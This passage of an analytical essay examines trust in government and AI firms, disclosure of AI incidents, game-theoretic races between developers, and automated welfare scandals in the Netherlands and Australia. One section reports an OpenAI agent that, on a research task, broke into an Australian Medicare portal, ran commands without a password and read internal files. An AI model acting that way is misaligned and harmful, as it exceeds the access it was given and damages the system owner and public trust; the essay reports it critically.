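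On this question, people with more confidence in government had a stronger preference for government-made rules than people with less. Those who trusted technology firms had a weaker preference for government, though they still leaned slightly towards it. Lundgren and Tallberg call these comparisons exploratory. They made several without planning them in advance, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance.

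Even so, the results help explain the original puzzle. People's support for regulation seems to depend mostly on how dangerous they think AI is, and their choice of who should write the rules depends partly on whom they distrust less. An American who distrusts both the federal government and technology companies can consistently want strict rules without wanting either to write them. The experiment offered no third option, such as an independent agency, which such a person might have preferred.

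The preference for government-made rules was largest, at 4.6 points, in policing, where the state would be writing rules for its own officers. Respondents may have been thinking of the companies that sell the software. But some governments have used surveillance against their opponents, so this preference is worrying if no court can enforce the rules.

These findings weaken one version of the claim that distrust leads to weak regulation, because distrust of government doesn't seem to reduce demand for AI rules in the seven countries. Lundgren and Tallberg say the American approach, which favours innovation, companies and national control, matches public preferences least, including those of Americans. If they are right, voters' distrust isn't keeping American rules light. Distrust could still do harm later, for example if legislators agree on a bill's aims but not on an agency they would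 trust to enforce it.

### The Medicare breach

Regulators can act only on what they know, and AI companies hold most of the records of what their systems do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of the breach from OpenAI in September. Nobody had told the agent to break in, so this wasn't misuse, but if a criminal had been directing it, much of the evidence would still have been in OpenAI's logs.

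The website belongs to the agency Services Australia and publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in parliament at a senator's request. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, then got into the Medicare portal.

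| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

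In its email, OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal files, obtained a list of others, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records or other personal information. In a later apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds the company's explanation that the model was internal and lacked the safeguards of its public products.

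Albanese's account differs little on the technical facts. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said that the agent had reached both public and non-public files, that the portal held non-sensitive statistics, and that the government didn't believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and he called the way it did so "unacceptable". OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, so the message sat unread for a day and a half. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the breach may have extended to three other government systems.

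Albanese's criticism is fair, but OpenAI's slow reporting caused less than a third of the delay. Of the 97 days before the public knew, about 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, another 29 before it emailed anyone in Australia, and 14 more before Albanese's announcement. A law requiring companies to report such incidents within three days of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, so finding it sooner would have required better monitoring at the time.

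Services Australia has also been slow to disclose data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of them (71%), the agency took 50 days or more to report the breach after learning of it. These delays aren't strictly comparable with those of AI companies, because an agency may need time to work out whose data it has lost, but they suggest that slow disclosure is a problem with large organisations and not just with AI companies.

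### When honesty pays

Distrust could make companies more or less willing to disclose incidents, depending on what angers the public. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company 10 in fines and lost business, while being caught hiding one costs 50. The expected cost of hiding it is 50 multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a company that cares only about these costs will disclose the incident if that chance is above 20%.

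Now suppose the public takes any admission as proof that the whole company is rotten, as Saunders expects in a low-trust society. If the company then loses 40 by admitting the incident, admitting it is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above 80%. But if distrust makes people angrier about cover-ups and no angrier about admissions, so that the company loses 100 if caught, admitting the incident is better whenever that chance is above 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that companies will be more honest with a suspicious public if it reacts more harshly to concealment than to bad news.

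Albanese's response came fairly close to this. He criticised the delay, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced a forensic investigation. Xinhua reported that, after the apology, he described the company as having been constructive and open since the disclosure. OpenAI promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026) and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary inquiry. The government plans an AI safety law in 2027.

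None of this shows how many incidents companies have kept to themselves. When outsiders have almost no chance of discovering an incident, even slight harm from admitting it gives a company a reason to stay silent. Inspectors with access to company records could fix this where public attitudes can't, because they would make discovery more likely whatever the public thinks.

Governments also have reasons to control the timing of bad news. Information Age reports that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Outsiders can't easily tell whether staff in that position want time to secure the portal, which is reasonable, or want to avoid embarrassment, which isn't. The public knows as much as it does about the delays on both sides because a senator could demand the documents.

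### Harari's paradox

Developers often justify haste by saying they can't trust their rivals, yet they expect to be able to trust the AI they are building. Harari calls this a paradox and points out that people have thousands of years of experience dealing with other people and almost none dealing with superintelligent machines.

The two beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, because a rival has interests of its own, while a developer can train its machine, test it and switch it off if it fails. A developer might also distrust every powerful AI, including its own, and still want to build one first because it trusts a rival's even less. Harari's argument is strongest against a developer who claims that its own system will be safe, because hurrying leaves less time for the tests that would justify the claim. The Medicare breach is a small example of the difficulty, since OpenAI's staff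 didn't intend their agent to break into the portal and took weeks to find out that it had.

Haste also affects the risk of misuse. Before releasing a model, a developer can check whether criminals could use it for fraud or to break into computers, and can train it to refuse such requests. A company that fears a month's delay could lose it the lead has a reason to do less of this testing and training.

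### A game between two developers

A simple game shows when distrust alone is enough to cause a race. Two developers each choose either to hold back and test thoroughly before going further, or to race. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is what developer A gets and the second is what developer B gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

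Both developers do best if both hold back. Here a developer that races alone gets only 3, perhaps because its rushed system causes accidents that hurt its own business. But holding back is risky, because a developer that does so alone gets nothing.

Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than two-thirds. If A puts the chance at 60%, A races, even if B was going to hold back. B reasons the same way about A, so two companies that would both have kept an agreement can end up with 2 each instead of 4.

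The race between developers is the clearest case in which distrust itself causes harm, because two trustworthy developers could still race if they distrust each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each may be tempted to hunt a hare alone.

Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when there are more competitors. Suppose a developer has four rivals and gets nothing if it holds back while any of them races. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the developer could trust each rival and still decide to race.

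If a lone racer gets 5 in the original game, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Holding back would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible because *p* is a probability. Even a developer certain that its rival would hold back would still race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and building trust doesn't solve it, because each side is right to distrust the other.

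AI developers face a different game depending on how much winning is worth. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within a few months, or if a rushed system is likely to harm its maker, the payoff from racing alone may be only 3. If the winner can use its AI to build still better AI and stay ahead permanently, that payoff may be 5 or far more. Developers probably disagree about this, and one that expects the winner's lead to last will race even if its rivals don't.

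Penalties and inspection can each change the second game. If racing brings an expected penalty of *F* (the size of the fine times the chance that it is imposed), holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than 2 − *F*. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. With an expected penalty above 2, holding back is the better choice even if the developer is certain that its rival will race.

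Inspection can work even without fines. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of immediately spotting a lone racer, in which case the other developer also starts racing and each gets 2. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff when *p* is greater than 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). If inspectors catch half of all lone racers, the required trust falls to two-thirds, as in the stag hunt. If they catch 80%, it falls to about 22%. These results depend on the invented payoffs, but they show how enforcement can replace trust, much as Schneier says that law lets strangers rely on one another.

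### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for help of this kind in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Automated development is also the kind of progress most likely to make a lead permanent, and so to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by racing even if the others slow down.

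In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. If the developers are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, this sort of public agreement might be enough to slow them down, since each needs only to believe that the others will probably hold back.

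However, such statements are weaker evidence than they seem. In the first game, a developer that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so it gains by persuading the rival to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of the same form in 1990. Executives have a reason to call for restraint whether they plan to slow down or to race, so the call alone doesn't show which they plan to do.

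Asking for binding rules is more informative, because a developer that planned to race would be asking to be punished. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed such rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

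In terms of the game, the evaluators provide the inspection and the power to block training provides the penalty. The fixed wait makes compliance easier to check. "Slowing down" is so vague that any company can claim to have done it, but an evaluator can check whether a particular model was in use before a particular date. The evaluators would need good access to do this, given that OpenAI took weeks to notice what one of its own agents had done. Legislation also has an advantage over a private pact, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree to delay their products.

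Whether American rules would be enough depends on how likely foreign rivals are to hold back. In the example with four rivals, suppose that three are American and a law makes them certain to hold back. The chance that all four hold back then rises from 66% to 90%, well above two-thirds. But if the fourth is a Chinese company that seems only 50% likely to hold back, American developers would still prefer to race, and a law that stopped them would leave them exposed. Trump's fear of losing ground to China is a good reason to want international inspection, as the employees did in their letter. It is a weaker reason to reject any wait at home, because a lead of more than 90 days would survive one.

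David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had a different objection. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape regulation to benefit themselves. His suspicion is reasonable, because companies at the frontier can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can, and a wait that applies to every laboratory doesn't change their order. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to share its views.

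But self-interest doesn't show that the plan is bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 2 if both race and 4 if both hold back, so a purely selfish company would ask for penalties on everyone, including itself. We would expect the same request from companies trying to keep out competitors and from companies trying to escape a race. We would learn more from whether a law's rules apply only to the most powerful models, whether the evaluators answer to the government and publish their findings, and whether a small company can comply at a reasonable cost.

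Sacks's charge also shows how public distrust can hinder a remedy for distrust between rivals. Even people who want safety rules may distrust both a proposal from the head of an AI company and the government that would enforce it. The proposal might therefore attract more support if a body independent of both the company and the government carried out the inspections.

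## When trust does the harm and distrust protects

Several writers on trust think that raising trust is the wrong aim, because trusting an institution helps people only if it deserves their trust. If they are right, raising trust may not make people safer, even if low trust makes the misuse of AI more dangerous.

### Trust that follows the evidence

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separates the attitudes that pollsters record from judgments. In a 2007 British poll, for example, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. A judgment concerns a particular doctor or promise, and it should depend on evidence. Someone with a low opinion of bank managers may sensibly trust one who has dealt with her honestly for years.

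O'Neill concludes that polls give no useful evidence of who is trustworthy. People misplace both trust and distrust. Investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and so put their own and other people's children at risk of measles. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the British parliament. She argues that the aim should be to trust people who are trustworthy and refuse to trust anyone else.

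That is hard to do, because dishonest people hide the evidence. Audits and inspections can supply it indirectly, but only if non-experts can use what the auditors publish. If only engineers can follow an audit of a face-recognition system, the audit might improve the system without helping anyone else decide whether to trust it. In excerpts from her 2002 Reith Lectures published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill also accepts that checks never remove the need for trust, because somebody has to trust the people who do the checking.

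The political scientist Russell Hardin ties trust even more closely to reasons. In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that I trust you when I think you have an interest in looking after my interests, because you want our relationship to continue. A benefits official has no such relationship with a claimant she will never meet, and neither does an AI company with one of its millions of users. *Finding Trust in Government* recounts that Hardin therefore concluded that most citizens of large modern societies cannot trust their government in this sense.

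Low-trust societies need not fail. According to the publisher's description of *Distrust*, a collection Hardin edited, distrust is the better response when it protects against harm, and the framers of the US constitution limited the government's power because they assumed nobody should trust it. In *Government without trust*, Hardin (2013) suggested that falling trust may not be a symptom of a serious problem, because a globalised economy needs governments less. That reason is hard to accept if people expect governments to restrain AI companies. Möllering (2013) replied in *Trust without knowledge?* that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far.

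*Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) compares how much people in about 80 countries trusted their government, parliament, parties and civil service with experts' ratings of how well those countries were governed. In 43 countries with relatively free expression and media, people trusted better governments more. In 35 countries with less freedom, trust had no significant link to the quality of government, and people expressed more trust the less democratic the regime was. Norris calls unwarranted trust "credulous" and unwarranted mistrust "cynical". Her remedy, in *In Praise of Skepticism*, is to "trust but verify".

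The finding for less free countries needs careful interpretation. Norris's "closed" group includes China and Vietnam, but also Mexico and Brazil, which have competitive elections and critical newspapers. Very low trust in Mexico and Brazil may explain part of the pattern, and fear of speaking openly probably explains more. Even among the open countries, the expected link appeared only where people were relatively well educated.

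Still, the result is a problem for the amplification claim, because it makes bad government a likely confounder where the media are free. Low-trust countries could then have more AI misuse even if distrust were protecting people there. Cleary and Stokes (2006) go further in *Democracy and the Culture of Skepticism*, arguing from their work on Argentina and Mexico that scepticism marks the political culture of democracies that work well.

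### How Dutch officials chose families to investigate

The Netherlands and Australia are useful tests because their institutions are comparatively strong. They scored 78 and 77 on the 2024 Corruption Perceptions Index, well above the United States. Yet officials in both countries used automated systems to pursue large numbers of people for money they did not owe.

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. In 2013 Dutch television reported that criminals had brought Bulgarians into the country to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher checks. The tax authority, which paid the childcare benefit, then used two methods to choose which families to investigate.

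Officials chose which parents to check in two ways. The first didn't need an algorithm, because a special team picked childcare agencies that it suspected of fraud and investigated the parents who used them, on the working assumption that about 80% were at fault. The second used a risk model trained on earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no explanation of why a family had received a high score.

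Being selected would have done limited harm if the checks had been fair, but the tax authority read the law so strictly that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs lost the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document the last €200 of her share might have to repay all €10,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the compensation scheme later recognised well over 30,000. Nobody has established how many of them the model selected, so it would be wrong to count them all as victims of AI.

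In 2014 the lawyer Eva González Pérez took up the case of parents at one agency. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice. The country's highest administrative court also supported the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who used the proper channel and appealed lost their cases.

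Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the next month. In the March 2021 election, the prime minister's party again won the most seats.

### How Robodebt created false debts

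Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used no machine learning. The welfare department took a person's annual income from tax office records and spread it evenly across 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the public inquiry, explains that this method assumed stable earnings. Many claimants had irregular hours, and students often worked for only part of the tax year.

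A hypothetical student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed no benefit, then earned nothing for the other half and correctly received $500 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

| Per fortnight | Working half of the year | Studying half of the year |
|---|---:|---:|
| True earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $500 | $500 |
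| Benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due, using averaged earnings | Not claimed | $300 |

The averaged figures imply that the student was overpaid $200 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in total, although the student owed nothing. The error came from treating wages earned before the claim as if they were earned during it.

A person could avoid such a debt by proving what they had really earned. But *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, says the scheme covered overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. People therefore had to find very old payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says some people couldn't respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The safeguards for vulnerable people often lapsed.

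*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, an average of nearly $2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement that blames the rival party, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. The lower count is safer to use, and the harm is serious even at that number.

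Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way could be unlawful. From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but these decisions were unpublished and applied only to the person who had appealed, so the department could cancel one debt and keep sending letters to everyone else. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the eventual inquiry also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two of the bodies that should have caught the problem.

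The scheme stopped after legal aid lawyers brought a case in the Federal Court that the government could not defend. In November 2019 ministers announced that they would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action the following year and reduced the averaged debts to zero. A new government set up the commission in 2022 with the power to compel evidence. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations.

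### Whose trust caused the delay

Too much trust in government only partly explains the harm in Australia and the Netherlands. Some people paid false debts because they assumed that an official letter must be right, but the public soon became suspicious. The Australian government expanded Robodebt in the second half of 2016, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that it faced heavy public criticism by the end of that year. Ministers took almost three more years to stop raising debts from averages alone.

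Trust did more harm when it came from the people whose job was to check. Dutch judges largely accepted the tax authority's reading of the law, and Australia's Ombudsman published a report in 2017 that ministers could cite to defend the scheme. Many citizens in both countries were sceptical, but their scepticism had little effect until it reached somebody who could demand documents or make a binding ruling. This slightly qualifies O'Neill's argument, because well-placed distrust protects people only if they can act on it.

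The state's distrust of claimants also helped to cause both scandals. Officials treated a missing receipt or an irregular income as a sign of dishonesty, and politicians thought voters wanted them to be tough. In the Netherlands, suspicion fell especially on people with foreign nationality or roots. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) argues that distrust of institutions is most clearly warranted among groups that have historically faced oppression. Dutch minority families who distrusted the tax authority had better evidence about it than neighbours it had never contacted.

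The cases support two readings. One is that misplaced trust among overseers let the harm continue, which counts against any claim that high trust makes people safe. The other is that courts, newspapers and inquiries eventually exposed and stopped the harm, and could do so only because enough people still trusted them.

### What the scandals did to trust

*Accountability and justice* says that Robodebt made people less willing to engage with and trust government services. This is plausible for people who received false debts, but the paper doesn't give the size of the effect, and national surveys don't settle the question. In the OECD's surveys, the share of Australians with high or moderately high trust in the national government rose from about 38% in 2021 to about 46% in 2023, a period that included the royal commission's hearings. The Dutch share fell from about 49% to about 44% over the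 same period.

Neither change measures the effect of the scandal alone, because Australians elected a new government in 2022 and the Dutch had been through a pandemic and a very long coalition negotiation. Still, the Australian figures show that a country can investigate a terrible failure in public without national trust falling. Perhaps some people thought better of a state that was willing to expose its own failure, or blamed only the politicians they had just voted out.

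In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions with the help of a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. The 904 members of the public they tested were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person being judged, whichever source it came from. The researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the benefits scandal and found no such pattern. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is a reasonable guess, but civil servants may always have differed from the public, and they may have been more careful in the study than they are at work because the scandal had just brought down the government.

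Distrust can protect people, which matters for the idea of a loop in which AI causes harm, the harm lowers trust, and lower trust leads to more harm. Suppose each unit of harm lowers trust enough to cause *g* further units later. The total is then 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is between −1 and 1. If *g* is 0.2, the loop adds 25% to the original harm. If distrust instead makes people catch later abuses sooner, *g* could be −0.2, and the total would be about 17% less than the original harm. The scandals are decent evidence that automated harm can lower victims' trust, but much weaker evidence that their distrust then leads to more harm.

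O'Neill complicates the loop by observing that Britain spent decades strengthening systems of accountability while polls reported falling trust. She attributes this partly to bad behaviour by some institutions and partly to the new checks, which produced information that ordinary people couldn't use. Another possibility is that checks work partly by publicising failures. An institution may then become more trustworthy even as trust in it falls, and a survey would record only the fall in trust.

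### Harm that never comes to light

Correction in both countries depended on institutions that many others lack. Robodebt's victims needed publicly funded lawyers, a court that could rule against the government and an election that replaced it. The royal commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints part of the commissioner's preface. A government that controlled the courts and press could run the same income formula for decades, and few victims would learn that hundreds of thousands of other people had also received unexplained debts.

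In Serbia, an inquiry stalled earlier. In 2022 the country introduced a partly automated register to check who qualified for social assistance, and a local legal group, the A 11 Initiative, took up the cases of people who lost their payments. The authorities refused to give the group the system's source code, so outsiders couldn't check how often the system had caused the losses.

Counts of known AI abuses are therefore a poor way to compare countries. Suppose a country with strong checks has 100 abuses, of which 60 become known, while a country with weak checks has 300, of which 30 become known. The first country would appear to have twice as many abuses as the second, when it actually has a third as many. Databases of AI incidents have this problem because they draw mainly on news reports, so they tend to contain more cases from places with an active press.

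Comparing growth instead of totals avoids some of the error. If AI doubles abuse in both invented countries and the share recorded stays the same, the recorded numbers also double, to 120 and 60. A researcher would get the proportional rise right, but would see 60 extra abuses in the first country and 30 in the second, when the true increases are 100 and 300. If AI also makes abuse easier to hide, even the proportional rise could be wrong. For example, if the share recorded in the second country fell from 10% to 5%, its recorded total would stay at 30 while abuse doubled.

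Abuses hidden by weak checks can bias a test of amplification in either direction, depending on the countries. They make distrust look safer than it is where weak checks go with low trust, but they make trust look safer than it is in an authoritarian state where people report high trust. The Dutch and Australian cases therefore show that serious automated harm can happen under strong institutions, but not whether it is more common there.

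### Employees who don't check what AI tells them

People can also trust an AI system more than it deserves. In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of employees had at some point relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. The first figure sounds worse than it is because it includes 24% who had done so only "rarely", leaving 42% who did it at least sometimes. Some outputs, such as a suggested title for a staff newsletter, also don't need checking.

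More worryingly, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to examine its output critically, with a coefficient of −0.24 in the researchers' statistical model. Employees who knew more about AI were more likely to do so (0.41), as were those whose workplaces had rules on responsible use (0.11). Training had mixed results. Gillespie and colleagues report that 53% of trained employees regularly engaged critically with AI, compared with 40% of the others, but trained employees were also more likely to admit to careless or inappropriate use (63% to 46%). They may have been more confident, or better at recognising carelessness when surveyed.

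These are people's own accounts at one moment, so they can't show that trust caused the carelessness. Experiments are more convincing. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, but by less, from about 82% to 46%.

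*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested 758 management consultants. One task was a business problem that the researchers designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 60–70% of those who used AI. Consultants who used AI on tasks within its abilities worked faster and better, so relying on it was generally reasonable, but they couldn't tell which kind of task they had.

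Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, which makes relying on them more reasonable but may also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. If a system is wrong 20% of the time, someone who checks every answer finds an error about once in five tries. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they find one about once in a hundred, and most people would stop checking long before then. When people stop checking, they miss accidental errors, and they also make it easier to misuse AI by planting false information where an assistant will find it.

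### Why doubting everything doesn't protect people

Distrust is still not safe, because people who doubt everything will ignore true warnings as well as fraudulent messages, as O'Neill's vaccine example shows. Suppose someone receives 100 phone calls that seem to come from their bank. Ninety are genuine fraud warnings, and ten come from criminals who have used AI to clone a bank employee's voice. Ignoring a genuine warning does 1 unit of harm, and believing a fake one does 10.

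A person who believes every call loses 100 (10 frauds × 10), and blanket distrust is only slightly better, with a loss of 90 (90 missed warnings × 1). Someone who judges 80% of each kind correctly loses only 38, from 18 missed warnings and 2 successful frauds. In this example, judging more than about 53% of each kind correctly is enough to do better than either blanket approach, so even weak evidence is worth using.

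Scepticism has less of an advantage when almost all calls are real or almost all are fake. If only one call in 100 is fake, someone who believes everything loses 10, and a sceptic has to be right about 91% of the time to do better. If 90 are fake, someone who believes nothing also loses 10, and the sceptic has to be right about 99% of the time. It can therefore be sensible to trust everyone in a very honest society or no one in a very dishonest one. Careful judgment helps people most between these extremes, where only some institutions deserve trust.

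Experts can also trust AI too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The mammography study found the opposite error, too much reliance on wrong suggestions. A campaign to make doctors either more or less trusting of AI would therefore correct one error and worsen the other.

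Scepticism, unlike blanket distrust, responds to evidence. *Trust and Distrust* makes the related point that someone who withholds trust may simply be waiting to see, rather than distrusting. When a caller claims to be from the bank, a sceptical customer hangs up and rings the number printed on her card, while a cynic doesn't bother because he assumes the bank is in on the fraud. Norris, in *The Cultural Roots of Democratic Backsliding*, treats cynicism as the same sort of mistake as credulity, since both misjudge how an institution performs.

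But ringing the bank works only because the number on the card is genuine and someone honest answers. A Dutch parent who doubted the tax authority in 2016 could go to court, but the court gave the wrong answer. Citizens with no independent court or newspaper have even fewer ways to check what they are told. They may have good reasons for distrust but still be unable to tell a true warning from a false one.
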